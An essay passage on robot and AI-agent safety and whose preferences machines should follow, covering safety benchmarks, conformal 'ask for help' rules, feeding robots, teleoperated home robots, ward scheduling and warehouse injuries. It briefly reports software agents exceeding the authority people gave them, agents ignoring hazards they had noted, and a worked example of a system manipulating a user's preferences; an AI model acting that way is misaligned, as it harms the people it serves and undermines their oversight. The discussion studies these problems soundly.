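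The models did especially badly at applying a robot's physical limits. In one task, the model is told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, then has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift. On tasks like this, models pointed to at least one forbidden object between 38.6% and 75% of the time. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) concludes from ASIMOV-2.0 that making models larger is not enough for them to understand physical safety, and that they need training on robot scenarios.

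That conclusion already looks doubtful. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) claims that the model follows safety instructions and detects people nearby better than its predecessor and other leading models. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells customer-service agents, gives the following figures from Google's charts.

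| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google ran these tests on its own product, so the narrow win over Claude Opus 5 on safety instructions means little. Both general-purpose models did far better than ER 1.6, which Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, had presented in April as Google's safest robotics model to date. A household might therefore not need a specialised robotics model to get a sensible judgment about what is safe to lift, although the general-purpose models' developers may have added training on physical scenarios.

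The latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model directing a robot. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Her announcement gives no scores. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they go into service, argues that a good result would not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a hospital robot that passed every test might still not be allowed into an isolation room.

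### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

A model that answers safety questions well may still plan badly, because the ASIMOV tests prompt it to look for problems that it would have to notice unprompted during ordinary work. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, adds that one action can immediately change what is risky, which a fixed list of questions cannot capture.

SafeAgentBench, a simulated household benchmark, gives hazardous tasks to nine agents built on language models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, reports that with GPT-4, a model from 2023, the most cautious agent rejected only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. Another agent rejected 7% and reached the dangerous outcome in 51% of them.

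Those agents are old, but the problem persists. *LEASH* (November 2026) tested six models on a new benchmark called RoboRisk and found harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92%, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. Even the lowest rate would be hard to accept in a kitchen, unless the test scenarios are far more dangerous than normal cooking.

Refusing dangerous requests isn't enough either. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) contrasts SafeAgentBench with IS-Bench, where the instructions are harmless but danger arises during the task. If a resident asks for soup and a tea towel is next to the burner, the robot should move the towel and then heat the soup, because refusing would leave her hungry.

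*When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes an agent that mentioned obstacles in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans. Lack of common sense doesn't explain this failure, since the model had identified the obstacles correctly. In another evaluation, researchers halted tests on a real robot after unsafe actions by a leading model damaged the hardware.

Advocates can answer that the constitution check addresses this, because if a separate model examines every action before the robot moves, the planner no longer has to check for hazards itself. *LEASH* similarly adds a safety layer to the robot's software, in which the planner and three checkpoints share the same safety policy. The design seems sensible, but the checks also make mistakes. If a robot faced 50 decisions a day as difficult as Google's test items, a score of 97.9% would mean about one broken instruction a day.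 Most decisions at home are easier, but a robot makes many more than 50 a day.

Checks of this kind can also be too slow to prevent a collision. Utomo reports that ER 2's live video connection accepts only one image per second. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 metres between images, which is more than the 1.2-metre minimum distance calculated earlier. The robot therefore still needs a laser scanner or similar device to stop it.

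For hospital wards, the claim conflicts with the developer's own terms. The model may contain a great deal of knowledge about nursing, but Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as an example.

### Common sense that includes prejudice

A model that learns from what people have written can also learn their prejudices. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites earlier work by Hundt and colleagues, in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. The 2024 paper tests language models for direct discrimination in tasks closer to daily life, such as deciding how near a robot should come to somebody, what facial expression it should show, and how it should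 behave in a rescue or when helping at home.

A constitution check could easily miss this kind of discrimination. Suppose a model keeps a delivery robot one metre from most patients but two metres from anyone whose notes mention a psychiatric diagnosis. Both distances are safe and polite, so a check that examines one action at a time would pass both. The unfairness shows up only when somebody compares patients from the two groups. A rule to treat all patients equally would not help much if the model is shown only one patient at a time.

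ASIMOV scores each instruction separately, so the better results of 2026 don't show that newer models treat people more fairly. A hospital could check this itself before buying a robot by giving the model the same request many times, changing only the description of the patient, and seeing whether the robot's instructions change.

### What most people want and what this resident wants

Even an unprejudiced model with excellent common sense might not know what a particular resident wants. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that people differ over what is desirable, and they chose one label by vote. Jindal and colleagues dropped written scenarios on which their raters disagreed too much. Both are reasonable ways to build a safety test, but a perfect score would show only that a model knows what most people want, mainly in cases where most people agree.

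Households differ on many everyday decisions. Suppose a robot faces ten of them, such as whether to open the bedroom curtains or throw away yesterday's newspaper, and 80% of households would agree on each one. If a household's answers are independent of one another, the chance that it sides with the majority on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A robot that knew majority opinion perfectly and followed it would therefore get at least one decision wrong in roughly nine homes out of ten.

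But residents can tell the robot what they prefer. In this example, the average household departs from the majority on only two of the ten choices, so two sentences would be enough to correct the robot. That is far less work than providing the 50 or 100 labels per user in Kim and colleagues' experiments. For preferences that people know they have and can easily describe, there seems to be little reason to use a reward model instead.

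People may not even have to state the rule. *TidyBot* (2023), an early system for personalised tidying, gave a language model a few examples of where one person put things and had it summarise them. One prompt lists dried figs and macadamia nuts in a plastic box, and vinegar and peanut oil on the middle rack. A fitting summary would be that dried fruit and nuts go in the box and liquids go on the middle rack. The robot could then put away walnuts or soy sauce, which the person never mentioned.

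This is also a form of preference learning, since the evidence is what somebody chose to do. The language model makes it much easier by supplying categories such as "liquids", which a robot with a fixed list of features might lack. Its conclusion is also in words, so the resident can correct it. She may need to, because the same examples fit several rules. The middle rack might be for liquids, or for anything her toddler shouldn't reach, in which case the bread knife belongs there too. A model that picks the most common explanation is again relying on what most people would mean.

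The harder cases are preferences that people don't put into words. Some seem too obvious to mention, such as not cooking the cat. These are the best argument for general-purpose models. Others go unspoken because nobody imagined the situation, as with the nurse who didn't know the robot could open the ward doors. The model may have learned that patients need sleep, but it also has to detect that she is mistaken about what the robot can do.

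Matters of degree are difficult for a different reason. "Not so close" could mean one metre or one and a half, and the resident probably couldn't give a figure herself. Repeating "a bit further" would work for distance, but it works less well for the pressure of a hand helping her out of a chair, or for how much delay she would accept in exchange for a quieter robot. She may express these preferences better by pushing the robot or comparing two movements than by describing what she wants.

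Some people won't or can't speak up. A patient may not want to admit in front of visitors that the robot frightens her, and a guest may not feel entitled to give orders to somebody else's machine. Babies and some stroke patients can't give instructions at all. Common sense and a carer's account are useful in these cases, but so is evidence from behaviour. A robot that learns from what people do could keep its distance from a patient who turns away every time it enters, without being told to.

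The most common case is probably a resident who discovers a preference only when the robot violates it. If the robot puts her letters in the wrong drawer, she can tell it where they go, which solves the problem as long as it remembers the instruction. But telling it afterwards won't restore a letter it has already shredded.

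## The argument for leaving decisions with the person

One reason to leave decisions with the person is that a machine that asks can work with much weaker predictions. A robot that asks before it shreds a letter only has to recognise that the owner might object, not what the letter means to her. The other reason is that many people want to decide for themselves, even when the machine would have guessed correctly. Tyler Schrenk, who had quadriplegia after a spinal cord injury, helped to design a feeding robot at the University of Washington. For a long time he had let only his mother feed him. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that with the robot "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge."

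Participants in *Care-receivers with physical disabilities’ perceptions on having humanoid assistive robots as assistants* wanted control over their days. They had to plan every appointment and social engagement around a human assistant's hours. Some thought a robot in the house all the time would let them do things on their own terms.

### What people using feeding robots want to decide

A person who wants to decide when to eat may not want to steer the fork. Many assistive robots therefore use shared autonomy, in which the person and the robot share control of a task. It lies between full autonomy and teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compares a robot that starts to help only once it is confident about what the person is trying to do with one that helps throughout the movement.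 The paper also cites earlier work in which users preferred more help on difficult tasks, even though it left them with less control.

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) examined how much help people want with eating. In a laboratory, a robot arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the low-autonomy mode, the participant chose the fruit, the angle of the fork as it entered the fruit, its angle as it reached the mouth, and when it approached. In each of three other modes, the robot took over one of the last three decisions. The researchers also repeated each of those three modes with a deliberate mistake, which the robot corrected after one try. Eight more people watched videos of an actor using the robot.

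The study found no statistically significant difference between the levels of autonomy. Ratings leaned towards low autonomy despite the extra effort, but with so few participants that could easily be chance. The design also favoured human control, because every option the participants could choose worked. The study therefore shows only that participants had no clear preference for more autonomy, not that people prefer less.

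In a study of robot-assisted feeding, one participant wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed. Another wanted the robot to act on its own until something went wrong, then ask him how to proceed. On average, participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time. The study did not test full manual control, which the researchers consider extremely difficult for feeding. One participant, who had access to a robot arm with no autonomy, estimated that using it to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half.

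The robot that Schrenk helped design came from the same laboratory. The user taps a piece of food on a camera image, and the robot works out how to pick it up. By default, it then waits for permission before approaching the user's mouth. The user can pause it, send it back or steer it directly at any time. Five people with motor impairments used it to eat a meal in an office or conference room, and Jonathan Ko, a co-author with quadriplegia, used it to eat in a cafeteria.

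Eating this way was slow, with a median time per bite of 60 to 146 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Most users still rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. Their usability scores ranged from an A+ to an F. The F came from a man who could sometimes feed himself by other means and had less to gain.

Ko then used the robot for ten meals over five days at home. Before each meal he checked the arm's positions and changed them to suit his bed or wheelchair, the plate, and the laptop in front of him. When poor lighting interfered with the robot's face detection, he didn't want it moving towards his eyes by itself, so he steered the fork. He found a starting position from which one button press would bring the fork to his mouth. But when the researchers discussed letting him adjust the robot's model of nearby obstacles, he told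 them to automate it.

Ko is only one user, he is also an author, and researchers were in the room, so his experience cannot show how other households would manage with the robot. Still, his choices fit the earlier comments, in which people wanted to decide what to eat and when, and how the robot moved near their face, but were happy to leave the geometry to software. A robot could learn some of these preferences, but Ko's settings depended on where he was sitting and what was on the table, so letting him change them was simpler than predicting them.

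### What workers want from software agents

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on a computer. The workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether automation might threaten their job. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI system to do the whole task for them.

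A second question used the Human Agency Scale, which measures how much a person is involved in a task. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H3 it works as an equal partner with a person, and at H5 it needs continuous human involvement. Fifty-two AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks by what agents could do in early 2025.

Workers gave automation an average score above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments with clients the full 5, while in arts, design and media only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3. Wishes and capability were only weakly related:

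| | High capability | Low capability |
|---|---|---|
| High desire for automation | 43.1% of tasks | 12.7% |
| Low desire for automation | 31.6% | 12.6% |

The 31.6% are tasks that agents could do but workers would rather keep. If agents also learn to do the tasks in the bottom right, and workers don't change their minds, that share will rise to about 44%. Some of this has probably happened already, since the capability ratings are well over a year old.

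On the Human Agency Scale, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and the experts chose more involvement than the workers did for the rest. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues describe these answers as the involvement that workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who chose H3 may have wanted a part in the work or just doubted the agent. When asked how they imagined using AI at work, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings, and 45% of those people mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability. Better agents would win over some of these workers, but probably not the artists who want to make their own work.

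The survey's best evidence for asking people individually is a result in its appendix: differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in how much workers wanted automation. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but the low figure also means that two people who do the same task often want different things. An employer who decides task by task what to automate will therefore make the wrong choice for many workers, and could find out what they want by asking them.

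### A rule for when to ask

A machine that asked about everything would be unbearable. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give a robot a rule for deciding when to ask:

1. A language model proposes several possible next steps and adds the option "not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A program removes every option below a threshold.
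4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from those that remain.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases in which the right answer is known. The program ranks the confidence levels the model assigned to the right answer in N such cases, from highest to lowest. If the user accepts an error rate of ε, the threshold is the confidence level at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

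Suppose that in nine past cases, the model's confidence in the right answer was 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.08. A resident now tells the robot to put a letter away. The robot has three options: the desk drawer (confidence 0.60), the recycling (0.30) and the shredder (0.10).

| Accepted error rate | Position | Threshold | Options left | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
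| 30% | 7th | 0.55 | Drawer | Puts the letter in the drawer |
| 20% | 8th | 0.25 | Drawer, recycling | Asks which of the two |
| 10% | 9th | 0.08 | All three | Asks about all three |

With a permitted failure rate of 20%, the robot has ruled out the shredder. If the letter is an old bank statement that the resident wants shredded, neither remaining option is right and she has to stop the robot. The method guarantees that such failures will make up at most 20% of cases on average, however unreliable the model's confidence is, although a worse model leads to more questions.

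The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the past cases, so a robot calibrated in tidy show homes has no guarantee in a crowded flat. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the model has an accurate description of the objects in the room, and that the robot can do what it has chosen. That last assumption failed in a test in an office kitchen, where the robot settled on a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label.

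Another weakness is that the error rate is an average over all situations and weights all errors equally. A robot could meet a 10% target while mishandling every letter, as long as letters were rare. A household would do better to set a much lower target for actions the robot can't undo, such as shredding, and calibrate for those actions separately.

One experiment shows how much asking questions can make up for poor prediction. A robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked healthy food, but the researchers told its language model only some of that person's preferences. The robot completed 38% of trials when it acted on its best guess and 74% when it could ask questions, just short of the 75% target. It had to ask at least once in 92% of trials. A current language model should need less help with common sense than the 2023 model used here, but it would still have to ask about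 preferences that nobody had told it.

### When the person in control works for the company

The people who control home robots often live elsewhere. Some San Francisco households can pay $30 an hour for a humanoid from Tau Robotics to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. According to CBS News, technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise the robots remotely and step in when one gets stuck. The technicians also make ordinary household decisions. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that humans mostly direct this for now. If something goes wrong, a technician can make the robot lie down.

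1X gives the owners of NEO, its household humanoid, more say over who can connect to the robot. An employee can connect only after the owner has booked a session and admitted them by voice or phone, SMARTmania reports. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while the employee is in control. Owners can also steer NEO themselves, using an app and a headset.

These arrangements may well make the robots safer and more useful, but they don't give residents the kind of control that Ko had over his fork. The resident chooses the chore and whether to let an operator in. The operator then decides most of what happens during the chore, including what to do with the letter on the table.

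Both companies also use the sessions to train their models, so an operator's intervention can correct the robot's later behaviour. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, considers this some of the best training data the company has, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. But the robot can learn the operator's habits from this training instead of the household's.

Børnich describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 provide data from their homes so that the robot can improve. Owners can refuse, and 1X promises that the robot will still work. Koch expects Tau to phase out its technicians in about 2028 or 2029. Børnich also hopes for full autonomy, but thinks teleoperation will never disappear, partly because it has other uses. When he travels, he steers a NEO to attend meetings at his company.

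### What it costs to stay in charge

Making decisions takes attention. Ko ate while watching television, but he failed at two of his five goals, both of which involved eating while he worked. He had to keep watching the robot, and he couldn't dictate while chewing. People who steer a robotic arm through a wheelchair's controls also have to keep switching which movements those controls govern. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites a finding that this switching took up 17.4% of task time.

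A person who has to answer too often may start approving by habit. An office worker who has accepted forty sensible file changes from a software agent may not read the forty-first. Ren and colleagues assumed that people always answer faithfully, so their experiments don't measure this problem. The robot in the office kitchen asked for help in about two-thirds of its tasks, so if its owner answered one question in ten wrongly, the guaranteed success rate could fall by up to seven percentage points. Asking her to choose between the drawer and the recycling should help a little, because she can't answer with an automatic yes. Even a careful answer protects her only if the machine does only what she approved, and some software agents have exceeded the authority people gave them.

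Remote supervision saves the resident's attention but reduces her privacy. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, warned that Tau's cameras could capture receipts and bills. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view, but that doesn't hide a letter on the table. If the owner bars the robot from the bathroom, it can't clean there. Consent to data collection may not protect residents enough. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes to provide training data. The testers had agreed to this, but contract workers who labelled the pictures shared some, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups.

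A hidden operator also removes one attraction of having a robot. A participant in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* found it tiring to be pleasant to assistants all day and thought it would be easier to relax with a robot. That is unlikely to be true if an employee is watching through its cameras.

Some people can't supervise a robot, or can do so only with great effort. In *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, people with a disease that gradually paralyses the body found it strenuous to steer a robot arm with small head movements. One man preferred a human assistant, but said that being able to move the robot arm himself would matter a great deal if he could no longer speak. By then, the disease might also have left him less able to steer it. A robot that asked simple questions would demand less of him than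 one he had to steer, provided he could still signal yes or no.

Carers can take over some of the work, but their time is limited too. Ko expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, someone else must also make the decisions. A nurse who answers the robot's questions for such a patient should be guided by the patient's interests and the standards of nursing rather than the nurse's own preferences.

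## The argument that individual preferences are the wrong standard

If a nurse should set aside her own preferences when she answers for an unconscious patient, a robot should learn what good nursing requires rather than what she prefers. Some researchers think most machines that work among people should likewise learn what their role requires, even when everyone affected can speak for themselves.

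In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in detail against what they call preferentist views, which hold that a machine serves one person by satisfying her preferences and several people by satisfying some combination of theirs. They propose instead that a machine should meet the standards of its social role, and that everyone with a stake in its work should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the rules of the road even if its passenger would rather arrive sooner.

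### Why a preference can be a poor guide

Most methods for learning preferences assume that a person has a stable ranking of options and sometimes makes random mistakes in reporting it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so those preferences can change with the situation. People also make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging very low probabilities. A robot that treats the misjudgement as a preference may guard against very unlikely dangers.

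Collecting more answers doesn't necessarily help. The comparison formula depends only on β(R(A) − R(B)), and this product stays the same if β and every score change sign. A person who usually picks what she likes would therefore give the same answers as a person with opposite tastes who usually picks what she dislikes. The second explanation is implausible, but rejecting it requires a reason from outside the data.

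Sometimes a person has no ranking of the options for a robot to learn. Suppose a woman is torn between having a robot lift her frail father at home and moving him to a nursing home. A reward model would treat this as a tie. A small improvement to one option, such as a slightly gentler robot, would break a real tie, but she would probably still be torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant would recognise that the choice is hard, help her make an informed decision and leave it to her.

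Preferences can also adapt to bad conditions. A patient who has spent months on a noisy ward may stop asking for quiet, and a robot that learned from her would conclude that she doesn't mind noise. Some preferences are bad for other people. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives the example of an AI assistant sent to collect a prescription. The assistant should pay for the medicine and wait its turn, even if its owner is in a hurry.

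These objections don't rule out reward models for small jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept these models where people are willing to trade one value against another, as they do when buying groceries. Steering a cup of coffee round a laptop is that kind of job. Scheduling a robot on a hospital ward is harder, because the schedule affects several people, some with much more power than others.

### Adding up the preferences of a ward

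Suppose a hospital has to choose between two night schedules for its delivery robot. On the fast schedule, the robot drives past the beds whenever somebody orders something. On the quiet schedule, it saves up deliveries that can wait. A nurse, a manager and a patient each score both schedules out of 10.

| Schedule | Nurse | Manager | Patient | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
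| Quiet | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

A robot that maximises the sum chooses the fast schedule. A robot that protects whoever does worst chooses the quiet one.

The usual argument for adding up comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the people and the machine all satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that the machine always goes along with a unanimous preference. Harsanyi proved that the machine's score must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

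U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

He argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that a fair chooser would imagine having an equal chance of being each person. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and here they decide the result. If the patient's score counts w times, the fast schedule gets 18 + w and the quiet one gets 12 + 6w, so the quiet one wins if w exceeds 1.2. The three people's preferences can't determine whether the patient's score should get that extra 20% weight.

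A defender of adding up preferences could fairly object that the example leaves out most of the ward. With a second patient who feels as the first does, the quiet schedule wins 24 to 20. But the result then depends on whom the hospital asks, and staff are unlikely to wake patients to ask them. It also depends on whether a point means the same to everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who finds wearing a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill if the first didn't wear one. Most people would give more weight to avoiding the illness, but weighing the two preferences this way is a moral judgment that utility theory doesn't supply.

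Always protecting the worst-off person can impose large losses on others for a tiny gain. If a third schedule scored 9 for the nurse, 9 for the manager and 5.9 for the patient, the rule would still choose the quiet one, taking three points each from the nurse and manager to give the patient a tenth of a point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't commit to a single formula. They suggest giving more influence to the people a harm affects most, who also tend to know most about it, and perhaps letting the strongest objection decide when people seriously disagree. This would also matter for users who fit none of the large groups in Kim and colleagues' method.

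They favour rules that everyone affected could accept. The ward might let the robot carry urgent samples at any hour but otherwise keep it away from the beds at night. The nurse can justify the urgent deliveries to the patient, who can justify the night-time limit in return. The manager's wish for a better delivery count may carry no weight against a patient's sleep, given what a hospital is for. With such a rule, the robot also doesn't need to estimate everyone's scores.

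### The same robot on different wards

In hospitals, people's views of a robot depend a great deal on the work they do. In an ethnographic study, *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) observed people at a hospital that used TUG, an autonomous, box-shaped robot that carries drugs between wards and announces its arrival. They found sharp differences between the hospital's medical units and its post-partum units, which look after women who have just given birth. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes a post-natal worker who called the robot "my buddy", while staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying.

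Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and many felt the robot made more work for them than it saved. Traffic and clutter in the corridors also kept stopping the robot. The post-partum units had a steadier routine. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, adds that a maintenance worker there didn't have to move patients and so was always available to load the linen.

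The explanation for this difference supports norms more than preferences, although advocates of preference learning could cite the fact that one fixed way of behaving suited some units and not others. A nurse who moved from the post-partum unit to the cancer ward would presumably start to mind the interruptions too. A robot that had learned her personal tastes would then have to start again, while one that had learned not to interrupt people who are treating a patient could keep the same rule. The study compared units, not ways of programming the robot, so it can't show that the rule would have worked. It also concerns the staff's experience more than the patients'.

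More recent reports suggest that the problem persists. MultiCare, a health system in Tacoma, Washington, introduced 14 Moxi robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Nurses said the robots were annoying and got in the way, while administrators said they didn't make financial sense. It is hard to tell how typical this was, because when reporters for Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi, five confirmed that they still used it and the others didn't reply.

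ChristianaCare, a US hospital group, came closer to negotiating a role for its robots. In a three-year pilot that began in 2022, a nurse-led team deployed three robots across more than 80 inpatient units and worked out what the robots should do. But the partners the group names are all staff or suppliers, and patients also have to share the corridors with the robots. Thiel and colleagues studied how a robot might help with admissions and escorting patients to appointments, and concluded that hospitals need to consider patients and bystanders as well as nurses. They also found that nurses often did unnoticed work to keep the robot running, which a count of completed deliveries would not include.

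### What a resident gets from being heard

*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that a robot could predict a resident's wishes perfectly and still leave her worse off. The Sparrows point out that cleaners and care workers are often the only people a frail older person regularly sees. When a resident tells a cleaner where she wants her chair, another person takes her wishes seriously. A robot might put the chair in the right place, but the resident would lose that recognition, which the Sparrows consider part of what makes a decision feel like her own.

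They would accept robots that help staff lift patients or carry trays, as long as nobody cuts the staff's hours. They doubt this condition would hold, because staff made up 75–80% of the operating costs of Australian high-care homes at the time.

Their other argument is about deception. If a resident feels loved by a robot, she is happy because she believes something false. Most people want to be cared about, not merely to believe they are. On this view, a high satisfaction score for a companion robot could reflect how well the deception works, and a robot trained to raise the score would get better at deceiving residents.

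Neither argument fits everybody. Tyler Schrenk wanted a feeding robot so that he could feed himself, and another disabled person thought a robot would be a relief after a day of having to be pleasant to human assistants. People can also enjoy a robot while knowing that it is a machine. Sparrow and Sparrow answer that this pleasure won't last and is no better than having an interesting view from the window, but they were guessing about people they hadn't studied.

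Some people support care robots because there are too few carers. An essay published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, mentions the hope that robots will ease the burden on a shrinking younger population. The Sparrows argue that a country could decide to pay for more human care, so the choice isn't only between a robot and nobody. In the later *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow accepts that pessimistic estimates of what robots can do may prove wrong, in which case the argument against them would depend more on moral objections.

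Sparrow and Sparrow propose a deliberative poll to settle whether a use of robots is ethical. A representative group of older people would question roboticists and their critics, consider real alternatives such as shorter visits from a human carer, discuss the matter at length and then vote. The Sparrows expected such a group to reject most of the proposed uses, though they hadn't run a poll. Their test still relies on preferences, but they object to relying on the first answer an uninformed person gives alone.

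### Whose objective a warehouse serves

Warehouse workers often have little say in what the machines around them are for. In a working paper, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using data from more than 140 US sites between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They counted injuries that made workers miss work, such as broken bones, as severe. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but not absence.

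George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The rise in non-severe injuries was especially large in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. Robots had taken over much of the heavy lifting and walking, which left people with faster, more repetitive work. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere.

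Other figures seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. Engadget reports that an investigation by Reveal found serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. OnLabor quotes a rate of 7.9 per 100 workers at these sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at the others. These counts of serious injuries probably include workers who moved to lighter duties, whose injuries Burtch and his co-authors classed as non-severe. If a site without robots had 2 severe and 4 non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the study's percentages would change these to 1.2 and 7.1, so the total would rise by 38% while severe injuries fell.

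Amazon claims that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and lost-time injuries than its non-robotic sites. This claim is harder to reconcile with the other evidence, although it covers a later year. Raw comparisons by Amazon or its critics also can't separate the effect of robots from other differences between warehouses.

Amazon Robotics' chief technologist, Tye Brady, told Fortune (2019) that worker safety is the top priority and that the efficiency of people and robots working together lets the company pass on lower costs to customers. But if managers judge a system by how many items it handles, a picker who works faster improves the figure even if her wrist starts to hurt. A robot that learned the preferences of Amazon's managers and customers could easily speed up her work without accounting for her pain.

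Learning from the pickers would help only if their answers could change the targets. A worker who asked for a slower pace on her own might get a bad performance review. A standard that applied to everyone, such as a maximum pick rate with regular changes of task, would protect her better. George Mason University also recommends task rotation and realistic goals. The robots and the targets arrived together, so the injury study can't separate the harm each caused, but managers can change the targets without replacing the robots.

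### Machines that change what people want

A machine that learns from people may also influence what they want. Russell and Dragan, who helped build the case for preference learning, co-wrote a paper on this problem, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024). It replaces the single objective R with a family of objectives Rθ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. The machine's actions can change θ, so the same action may score well or badly depending on which version of the person judges it.

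In their main example, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure +100. His scores total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore expose him to the theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, although he would have objected at the start.

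The system could use Bob's original preferences throughout. That protects him if he starts out sensible, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep acting on the preferences he has as one. It also causes trouble for people who change their minds for ordinary reasons. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant should refuse if it follows her original preferences and order the food if it follows her current ones.

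Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either led the machine to influence people in ways they might not want or was so cautious that in many settings the machine could do nothing. Making the machine plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

We can't tell good influence from bad by the numbers alone. Suppose a rehabilitation robot persuades a reluctant patient to practise walking. She gives the first session −100, comes to value the exercise and gives every later session +100. The arithmetic is the same as in Bob's case, but most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence in Bob's case can seem desirable if the same mathematics is used to describe a different story. This problem is probably the best argument for role norms, because physiotherapy already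 has standards for such cases. A therapist explains the purpose, gets the patient's consent and stops if she withdraws it.

The examples are deliberately simple, and they don't show how often real machines manipulate people. The immediate concern is recommender systems and chatbots, which already train on people's reactions. A robot that learns to fold shirts has much less opportunity to manipulate anyone, though a companion robot that trained on months of a resident's moods would have plenty.

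### Norms have to be learned too

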